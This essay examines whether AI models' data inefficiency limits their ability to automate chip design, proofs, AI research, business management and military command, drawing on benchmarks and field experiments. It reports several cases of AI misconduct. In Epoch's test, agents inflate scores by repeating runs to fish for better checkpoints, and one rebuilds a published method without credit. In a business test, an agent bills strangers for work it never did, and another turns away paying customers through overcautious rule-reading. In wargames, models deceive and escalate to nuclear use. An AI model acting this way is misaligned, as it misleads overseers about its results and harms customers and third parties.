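A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must run and how much power it may use. Architects choose the overall structure, and engineers describe the logic in a language such as Verilog, which resembles a programming language. Software then converts the description into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and draws the wires between them. The company sends the finished layout to a factory, a step called tape-out.

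| Step | How engineers find out whether it worked | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to build | Sales | Years |
| Architecture | Simulated speed on sample programs | Hours to weeks |
| Writing the logic | Simulation, compared with a trusted model | Minutes to days |
| Gates and layout | Software reports on timing, power and spacing | Hours to days |
| Manufacture | Tests on the finished chip | Months |

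According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), bringing a leading-edge chip design to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. One tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, so companies look for bugs in simulation rather than by manufacturing the chip. This verification often takes more than half the budget.

At that pace, an architect sees perhaps ten to twenty designs through in a thirty-year career. But engineers also learn much of the craft from the software checks, which they run thousands of times before each tape-out. Kokotajlo's third premise therefore fits chip design less well than it would if finished chips were the only source of lessons.

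### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip was an early attempt to learn part of this work by trial and error. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2021. AlphaChip arranges a chip's macros, which are large components such as memory blocks. A neural network places them one at a time, a simpler program fills in the small cells around them, and a formula scores the result by estimated wire length and crowding. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring arrangements more likely.

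The network was trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from earlier designs, then for up to six hours on each new block. Twenty examples would be few even for a human apprentice, but the network could attempt each block many times because the formula scored every attempt.

Other researchers disputed the results. In 2023, a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that commercial software and an older technique often did better. They also found that the quick score poorly predicted the quality of the finished layout. Google's researchers replied that the group had left out the practice on earlier blocks and had used far less computing power. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, but outsiders can't repeat the original experiment exactly, because Google hasn't published those chips' designs.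 The complaint about the score matters most here, because fast practice is useful only if the quick score reliably predicts the quality of the finished layout.

### Agents that design a whole processor

While AlphaChip handled one step, Design Conductor, an agent that Krishna and colleagues built at the startup Verkor, went from a 219-word specification to a finished layout in 12 hours with nobody intervening. The specification was for a simple processor that handles each instruction in five stages, like an assembly line, with a target of 1.6 GHz. The best version reached 1.48 GHz. By the team's comparison, it is about as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011.

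The agent found its mistakes by running programs on its own design and on Spike, a software model of this type of processor, and comparing the results. In one test, the third value stored should have gone into register 2, but the agent's design put a different value into register 5. The agent traced the signals back to a jump instruction. This type of processor starts the next instruction before it has finished the current one, so after a jump it must discard any instruction it started by mistake, but the agent's design was completing it.

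The agent corrected the timing of its designs in a similar way. Its early designs often had paths between stages that were too slow, and it noticed only when the timing software reported the delay. It once mistakenly reasoned that a circuit would be faster if the Verilog had fewer lines that depended on one another, as if the circuit were an ordinary program. The timing reports eventually exposed such errors, but this took extra computing.

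In Mentat's *Design Conductor*, David Chin, one of the three, described this as "trading off experience for compute". Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* reports that the agent used many tens of billions of tokens on this simple design. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than fifty years to read ten billion. Much of the total was probably the same text read repeatedly, but no human designer works this way.

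People still supplied the goal and the means of checking whether the agent had met it. They had also written Spike, the manuals and the layout software. The specification had to be precise, because the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor when the specification didn't limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Krishna and colleagues also tried the agent on a far more complex 13-stage processor. It fixed faults there too, but they think experienced architects will remain essential for guiding such projects.

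Nobody could manufacture the 12-hour processor from its layout file, because the agent used ASAP7, a set of academic design rules that imitates a modern factory process but doesn't belong to a real one. Kai-Chieh Hsu, who has no institutional affiliation, came closer to real manufacturing with one workstation and a consumer AI subscription. Hsu's agent produced layouts for two similar processors designed to run at 100 MHz. Both layouts passed the design-rule checks for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, which is real but old.

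Commercial chips are much harder to design than either example. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested models on difficult work in eleven fields, including chip design. The best model scored 12% overall.

### Proofs nobody could test by experiment

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding out whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but the time these took still grew exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable, meaning that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles.

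*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October 2026 that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Each model had found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function.

The algorithms have no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or conditions, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Voss gives a threshold of 10^10000 variables for Anthropic's algorithm. So no experiment could have shown that either algorithm beats brute force, and a model couldn't have learned this from test runs and needed a proof. OpenAI also released its proof in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step.

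Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about colouring the points of a network in which every link has a rule, so that the colour of one end determines the colour of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies almost all the rules from networks where no colouring satisfies more than a few. This means that an efficient method for distinguishing them would also solve a huge family of problems that researchers believe to be intractable. It follows that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard.

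The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent many years trying to prove the conjecture. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", but still thought a more natural proof might exist. Her description makes it unlikely that the model was adapting a proof that people had nearly finished. However, people were making progress by other routes. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

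The same release included a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory and a method for multiplying *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, down from a previous best of about *n*^2.37.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives figures for the whole release. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model, which got results on roughly 9% of them. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failure cost as much as each success, the total cost per result, including failures, was about $1,000 to $11,000. Lean had fully checked 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

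### How a proof checker replaces examples

A student who practises proofs usually needs a teacher to find the mistakes. For a model, the proof-checking program Lean can do this. A developer can have the model write thousands of attempted proofs of a statement, and Lean accepts only the valid ones. Training makes the model more likely to produce the steps in those valid proofs, and it then moves on to harder statements. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion geometry system reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

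The model needs human examples mainly to get started. If it has learned enough from published mathematics to prove a certain kind of theorem once in a thousand attempts, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof. The model can also invent practice problems by changing a known theorem or splitting a hard one into smaller claims. In the earlier formula *n/r*, the number of examples it needs (*n*) may be huge, but *r* is limited only by computing power.

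This works because the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's attempts are right, and a check accepts all of those but also a fraction *e* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

| Share of attempts that are right (*p*) | Check never accepts a wrong answer | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 10% of wrong answers |
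|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 1% |

A fairly careful human grader, or a second model with a rubric, is good enough for tasks the model being graded already does well. On problems at the edge of that model's ability, such a grader would mostly reward mistakes. A proof checker stays reliable even when success is extremely rare, which helps explain why AI advanced so quickly on problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

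The checker also lets people trust proofs too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take a full-time employee about 24 years.

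A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) emphasises. This takes far less work than checking the proof. Szeider checked the formal statement of OpenAI's refutation and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

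Outsiders can't easily tell how much of OpenAI's success came from practice with a checker. The company published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results. But the skills that Lean can't score lagged behind. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it, and its citations were often irrelevant.

Kokotajlo's example was papers on AI theory, where a good theorem must also explain something about real AI systems. Lean can verify a proof about an idealised network, but it can't determine whether real networks are similar enough for the theorem to matter, which usually takes experiments.

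### Experiments with a score

Progress has been fast in some AI research that can be scored automatically. Clark cites a test in which Anthropic's models try to speed up a small training program. They made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would be expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked on a similar problem with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

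The engineers in these tests, human or AI, know roughly what kind of improvement to look for. Epoch AI set a harder task, in which AI agents had to invent a new method for the later stages of a model's training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Owen and Bye compared the results with SDPO, a method people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI training, and no internet access.

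Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times. The improvement seems to have come from techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. This can make a useless method look good, because if the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Repeatedly checking the same proof in Lean wouldn't help, because Lean returns the same result every time.

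Newer models released before the write-up was finished appeared to have been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. The agents had trouble making the method work even with this apparent prior exposure, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation.

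Owen and Bye say that recent models still did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The title of a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is consistent with that. But Forethought's route to a fast learner, described earlier, depends on AI inventing better learning methods, and Epoch's test is the closest available measure of that skill. The test shows that having a score isn't sufficient. The agents could measure their progress, but each attempt took hours of computing and the measurements were noisy.

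### Experiments without a score

A researcher often has no score and must decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked one of that paper's authors to grade what the agent wrote as a conference reviewer would. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the grader had spent months on the same question.

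They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the tabular data a model receives has changed since the model was trained. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other got a 1. Twelve collaborators had predicted the outcome, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance.

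The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

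More feedback didn't help much. The agents' reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both stopped before spending half of the money for running costs. A second attempt at the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, had most of the same problems.

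If an AI reviewer could reliably judge research, developers could in principle train models to satisfy it, just as they can train models to write proofs that Lean accepts. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't test it, because both papers reviewed were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The test didn't include Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Still, the graders criticized choices that better engineering wouldn't have fixed, and the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults.

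### How much of the work can a machine check?

Agents can probably speed up most of the labour in chip design. Krishna and colleagues expect that teams using agents will take the most complex designs to tape-out in three to six months, a sixth of the present time. All the work that agents can't speed up would then have to fit into a sixth of today's schedule. Krishna and colleagues have a product to sell, and their own agent has produced only a simple processor from scratch, so their estimate is more of a hope than a forecast. Still, it is plausible because much of the schedule is spent writing logic, testing it and correcting its timing.

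The choice of what to build is much harder to check. The designers of an AI chip must guess which kinds of network people will want to run when it goes on sale, and they can't simulate programs that nobody has written. Faster design would still help, because a company that needs six months to design a chip instead of three years doesn't have to predict as far ahead and finds out sooner whether it guessed right.

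AI research has more tasks where a machine can check the result, but only at great expense. OpenRSI, a project that tests agents on realistic model development, lists sample tasks that need between about 5,800 and 20,900 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for a single run. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the largest costs about $52,000, and a thousand attempts would cost $52 million. A learner that needs thousands of attempts can afford them when proving theorems in Lean, but not here. Verification can make up for poor data efficiency only when each check is cheap, so large experiments favor whoever learns the most from a few runs. Researchers reduce the cost by experimenting on small models first where they can.

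People disagree about how much AI progress depends on work that no machine can check. Clark thinks most progress comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI could advance the field this way without radical new ideas. He puts the chance above 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. But those few decisions may matter far more than the rest. Clark himself cites the Transformer as a rare insight that changed the field.

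## Running companies and commanding armies

Managing corporations and leading armies come first on Kokotajlo's list of transformative work, and they fit the necessity premise better than chip design does. Chief executives and generals make few large decisions, wait a long time for the results and have nothing like a proof checker. If slow learning is the obstacle for AI here, agents should fail at these jobs even when they can do most of the smaller tasks involved.

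Since 2025, researchers have let AI agents run very small companies. Nobody is known to have let one command an army, so the evidence about military command comes from history, wargames and the software that armies use to find targets.

### Shops run by AI

In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad, but the agent had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

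Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Nobody had trained a model to run a shop. The agent had better tools, such as a record of what it had paid for each item, and new instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic compared these procedures to institutional memory. People did much of the learning by watching the agent fail and writing down the lessons for it.

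A second agent, which acted as chief executive, contributed little. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Both were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions in January until an employee told them about a 1958 American law against onion futures.

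The office shop's customers worked in the building, and someone other than the agent had chosen the type of business. Andon Labs has since let agents run whole shops and cafés. Fortune explains that people there do the physical work but make none of the decisions.

These larger businesses have done worse. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a local report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.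 Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy, and somebody had to remind it.

A café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, set up the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. But in about a month it spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and took only $5,700 in sales, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of the spending was on setup, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited length of the model's input, because Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of it. In November, Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least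 as much as customers spent.

These failures mostly come from forgetting things that take few examples to learn, such as the fact that last week's gloves are still in the cupboard. A good stock record would prevent some of them. The lack of customers is harder to interpret, because many new cafés lose money and nobody ran the same premises with a human manager for comparison.

### Three days to find a business

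Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a broader test, because the agent has to come up with the business as well as run it. On 30 November 2026, three leading models each started five real companies with $1,000 apiece and had 77 hours to run them. The rules banned cold outreach and required delivery within a day (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen companies lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

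| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It didn't spend much on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Claude found products people wanted, such as same-day printed funeral programmes, but spent too much on finding buyers. Its funeral company took in $338 from two customers and lost $503, so it must have spent about $840.

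The test was too short to measure how well the models learn from customers. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while about 4% is typical for businesses run by people. At 1.7%, eleven sales imply about 650 clicks, or 130 per company. To find out whether a new web page would persuade 3% of visitors to buy instead of 2%, one of these companies would, by ordinary statistical standards, have to show each version to about 3,800 people. That would take six months at the same pace. The models had to rely almost entirely on prior knowledge of business, though a person would have had no more data, and Faisal reports no human entrants to compare them with.

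An earlier test had looser rules and worse results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each model $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, Grok 4.5 sent mass emails to job seekers, and almost every model chose to sleep for most of the time. Learning faster from these customers would not have helped much.

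### Simulated companies

Simulations can cover a year or more of a company's life.

| Test | What the agent runs | Best result by a language model | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | A vending machine for a year, starting with $500 | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra, average of five runs) | Not reported |
| CEO-Bench | A software startup for 500 days, starting with $1 million | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best of three runs) | $15.8 million |
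| CEO Arena | One of eight rival firms for 500 days, starting with $500,000 | Gain of $117,000 (GPT-6 Astra, average of 24 runs) | Loss of $47,000 |

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may try to cheat the agent and deliveries may arrive late. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. This steady progress contrasts with the results from the real shops, although a vending machine on a busy street doesn't have to attract people to an unfamiliar website.

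In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the agent's job is much more like an executive's. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It has to infer how satisfied its customers are from cancellations and complaints. The results of a decision may arrive weeks later. Of 16 models, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more money than they started with. Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two.

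A simple program with no language model did better than all of them. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight firms compete in one market, and a program of this kind beat five of the eight models. In the main tests, 145 of the 216 results were losses.

The researchers found these rules by trying many settings in a simulator and keeping those that worked, while each model had to decide as it went along. The rules' success therefore doesn't show that management is simple and the models are bad at it. The search is an extreme case of a slow learner. It had no knowledge of business and still beat frontier models, because it could replay the simulated company as many times as needed, which nobody can do with a real company.

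Both tests also clear the model's working memory every simulated week, except for a file of notes, so the model benefits from experience only if it writes the right things down. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plans until late in the run, while Claude Opus 4.7 settled early into spending less and waiting. The changing market also adds to the difficulty, since the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor.

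Some failures were more basic. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates an online shop whose revenue stays in escrow for nine days before the agent can withdraw it. Across 90 runs, agents overdrew the shop's bank account on 177 days. On 66 of those days, the agent could have covered the shortfall by transferring money from the shop's other account.

### Finishing a project and running a firm

AI does far better when a customer has already decided what to buy. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that professionals had been paid to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic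 reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

That is very fast progress on work that people get paid for. But each project comes with a brief and the files it needs, and a judge can assess the result immediately. The index leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or belonging to a team. Besides making good animations, the owner of an animation studio has to find clients, agree on prices, notice when a brief doesn't make sense and decide whether to hire a second animator for work that may never arrive.

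Even ordinary employment is harder than the index. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

These experiments give the necessity premise little support, though they don't refute it. The agents run companies badly, but many of their mistakes come from poor memory, excessive helpfulness or excessive caution. A model could overcome all of these and still need far more data than a person.

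### Prediction and judgment in war

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as a machine for prediction, which means using available information to fill in missing information. A decision also requires data to predict from and judgment about which outcomes matter. When the price of prediction falls, good data and good judgment become more valuable, much as cheaper printers increase the demand for ink.

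For example, software may report a probability *p* that a vehicle is a missile launcher and not a bus. If destroying a launcher is worth *G* and hitting a bus does harm *L*, firing is worthwhile only when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

A commander who thinks the harm is nine times as large as the benefit needs to be 90% sure, and one who thinks it is 99 times as large needs to be 99% sure. More pictures of vehicles will improve the estimate of *p* but can't determine *L*.

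Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by the quality of the data and the clarity of the judgment. The examples here are simplified.

| | Judgment is clear | Judgment is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automate it (payroll, routine supply) | People and machines together (intelligence analysis) |
| Poor data | Automation is premature (weapons that select targets in a crowded city) | Leave it to people (strategy and high command) |

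Business often provides the good data and settled aims that automation needs, because companies operate under shared laws and repeat similar transactions. In war, an enemy hides, lies and changes tactics. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack the data itself once an army relies on it. Their argument therefore supports premise 2 for armies, though for different reasons from Kokotajlo's. Even a machine that could learn from very few battles would still need to be told how much value to place on winning.

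Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). They expect AI to give the orders and people to carry them out, because planning is easier for machines than climbing stairs or searching a ruined building. The AI-run shops already divide work this way, with an agent that hires people to stack the shelves, though that doesn't mean an army should.

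The distinction between prediction and judgment also has a problem. A general doesn't decide every value of *L*. Governments set aims and rules of engagement, and officers interpret them for situations nobody foresaw. Language models can read such instructions and argue about how they apply, which the statistical systems of 2022 mostly couldn't. If an AI can interpret a superior's intentions about as well as a colonel does, people can delegate to it much of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment.

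Their point about data is harder to answer, but it applies to human generals as well.

### How many battles are there to learn from?

In 2021, the political scientist Eric Min published a dataset of battles in wars between states. It covers 1,708 battles in 97 wars from 1823 to 2003, or about 18 battles per war and nine to ten a year worldwide.

Most of these battles are of little use to a modern commander, who can learn little about drones from a cavalry charge in 1870. If a battle's lessons lose half their relevance every 20 years, the limit on useful experience described earlier comes to about 270 fresh battles for a learner who studies every battle. No commander has experience of a full-scale war between two nuclear powers, because there has never been one.

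Counting smaller events gives a much larger number. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program has recorded more than 300,000 violent events since 1989. But an entry typically gives the date, place, parties and number of deaths. It leaves out what the commander knew that morning and which other plans the staff proposed, the same gap that Reed sees in business records.

Data for recognising things on a battlefield is plentiful. In December 2024, Reuters reported that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video. An analyst can label a tank in a single frame, and the next frame provides another example. Nobody can label a decision to hold a town for another month in the same way, and a century later historians may still disagree about whether it was right.

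### Language models in wargames

Armies have few wars to learn from, so they have long used war games as well. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models run fictional countries. In each run, eight copies of the same model each controlled one country for 14 turns and chose among actions that ranged from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

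*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with more than a hundred national-security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. Their overall choices were fairly similar, but individual actions differed, and the models' simulated discussions between advisers contained too little real disagreement. Telling a model that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, changed the results surprisingly little.

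Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. They tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered.

These results are worrying for anyone who wants to give a model control of weapons, but they are weak evidence about the necessity premise. The models didn't train on the results of earlier games, so the studies measured their existing judgment in a crisis, not how quickly they learn. A fictional crisis may also lead a model to write the kind of story in which missiles are launched. And as with Reed's simulated election, nobody can tell whether the choices that win the game would work in reality.

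### Maven and the war with Iran

The American military started its Maven project in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. It grew into a system, built largely by the software company Palantir, that combines many sources of intelligence and helps staff match targets with weapons. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people in an army unit using the system did targeting work comparable to what had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

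The system had its largest test in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If checking a target properly took one person 20 minutes, checking them all would have required 14 people working nonstop for the whole day.

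This is the data-rich part of war. Maven can look for launchers, radars and command posts because analysts have seen and labelled many of them. Nothing in these reports suggests that Maven did the different kind of work involved in deciding whether to start the war, which losses would make Iran's government negotiate, and when to stop. Maven is therefore good evidence that AI can change how an army fights without learning quickly, but not that it can lead one.

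One of the American strikes hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

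If the officials are right about the outdated intelligence, a more data-efficient learner would probably not have prevented the deaths, because the people or software checking the target needed a recent picture of the building. The campaign's speed also fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, since a system that proposes targets faster requires more judgment per hour from the people who approve them.

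### How much do executives and generals learn from experience?

The necessity premise depends on people becoming good at running companies and commanding armies by learning from a few examples, but surprisingly little evidence shows that they do.

In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Paul Gompers and colleagues studied American founders backed by venture capital. The paper's first version counted a company as a success if it went public. First-time founders succeeded 18% of the time. Founders whose previous company had failed succeeded 20% of the time, so running a company until it failed seems to have taught them very little. Founders who had already succeeded did so again 30% of the time. Some may have learned from their success, but they may also have been more able to begin with, or have found it easier to attract investors and staff the second time.

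Experience can even do harm. Monika Hamori and Burak Koyuncu (2015) studied chief executives of large American companies and found that those who had already been chief executive of another firm got worse results than those who hadn't. In a 1999 study of 449 acquisitions, Jerayr Haleblian and Sydney Finkelstein found that companies with a little experience of buying other firms did worse than companies with none or with a lot. They suggested that managers wrongly apply the lessons of the first deal to a second one that only looks similar.

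Executives can still matter to a company's results. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2020) found that Danish companies became less profitable when their chief executives were in hospital, while the illness of other senior managers had no similar effect. It is less clear how much executives differ from one another. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that chance could explain much of the apparent difference between them, and Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that the difference was real and much larger than chance would produce.

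Much of what makes a manager good may be ordinary knowledge. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave a group of Indian textile factories free advice from consultants on standard practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The factories learned these practices from consultants rather than from years of their own results, and all of the practices are described in the text used to train language models.

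Reading about good management may not be enough, though. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser built on GPT-4 and found no improvement on average. Owners who were already doing well did about 15% better, but struggling owners did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

Generals have even fewer chances to learn. In 2017, Ethan Arsht collected data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia and estimated how much each general contributed to winning. Napoleon, who had 43 battles in the data, ranked far ahead of the rest. If each battle had one general on each side, the average general appears in about one battle. Wikipedia is more likely to cover famous battles, so generals fought more than this over a career, but still too few for much trial and error.

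Generals fight so few battles that it is also hard to tell a good general from a lucky one. In an old story, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves how many generals were great, and what made them so. Groves said about three in a hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five battles in a row. Fermi pointed out that if every battle were a coin toss, one general in 32 would win five in a row.

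Dwight Eisenhower is a good example for defenders of the premise. He had never commanded troops in combat before the landings in North Africa in November 1942. After further landings in Sicily and mainland Italy, he commanded the invasion of Normandy in June 1944. He plainly learned something from those three campaigns that a machine could not have learned if it needed three thousand. But his own experience of command was a small part of what won the battle in Normandy. He also had decades of study and staff work behind him, experienced subordinates, an enormous planning staff, and more ships and aircraft than the enemy.

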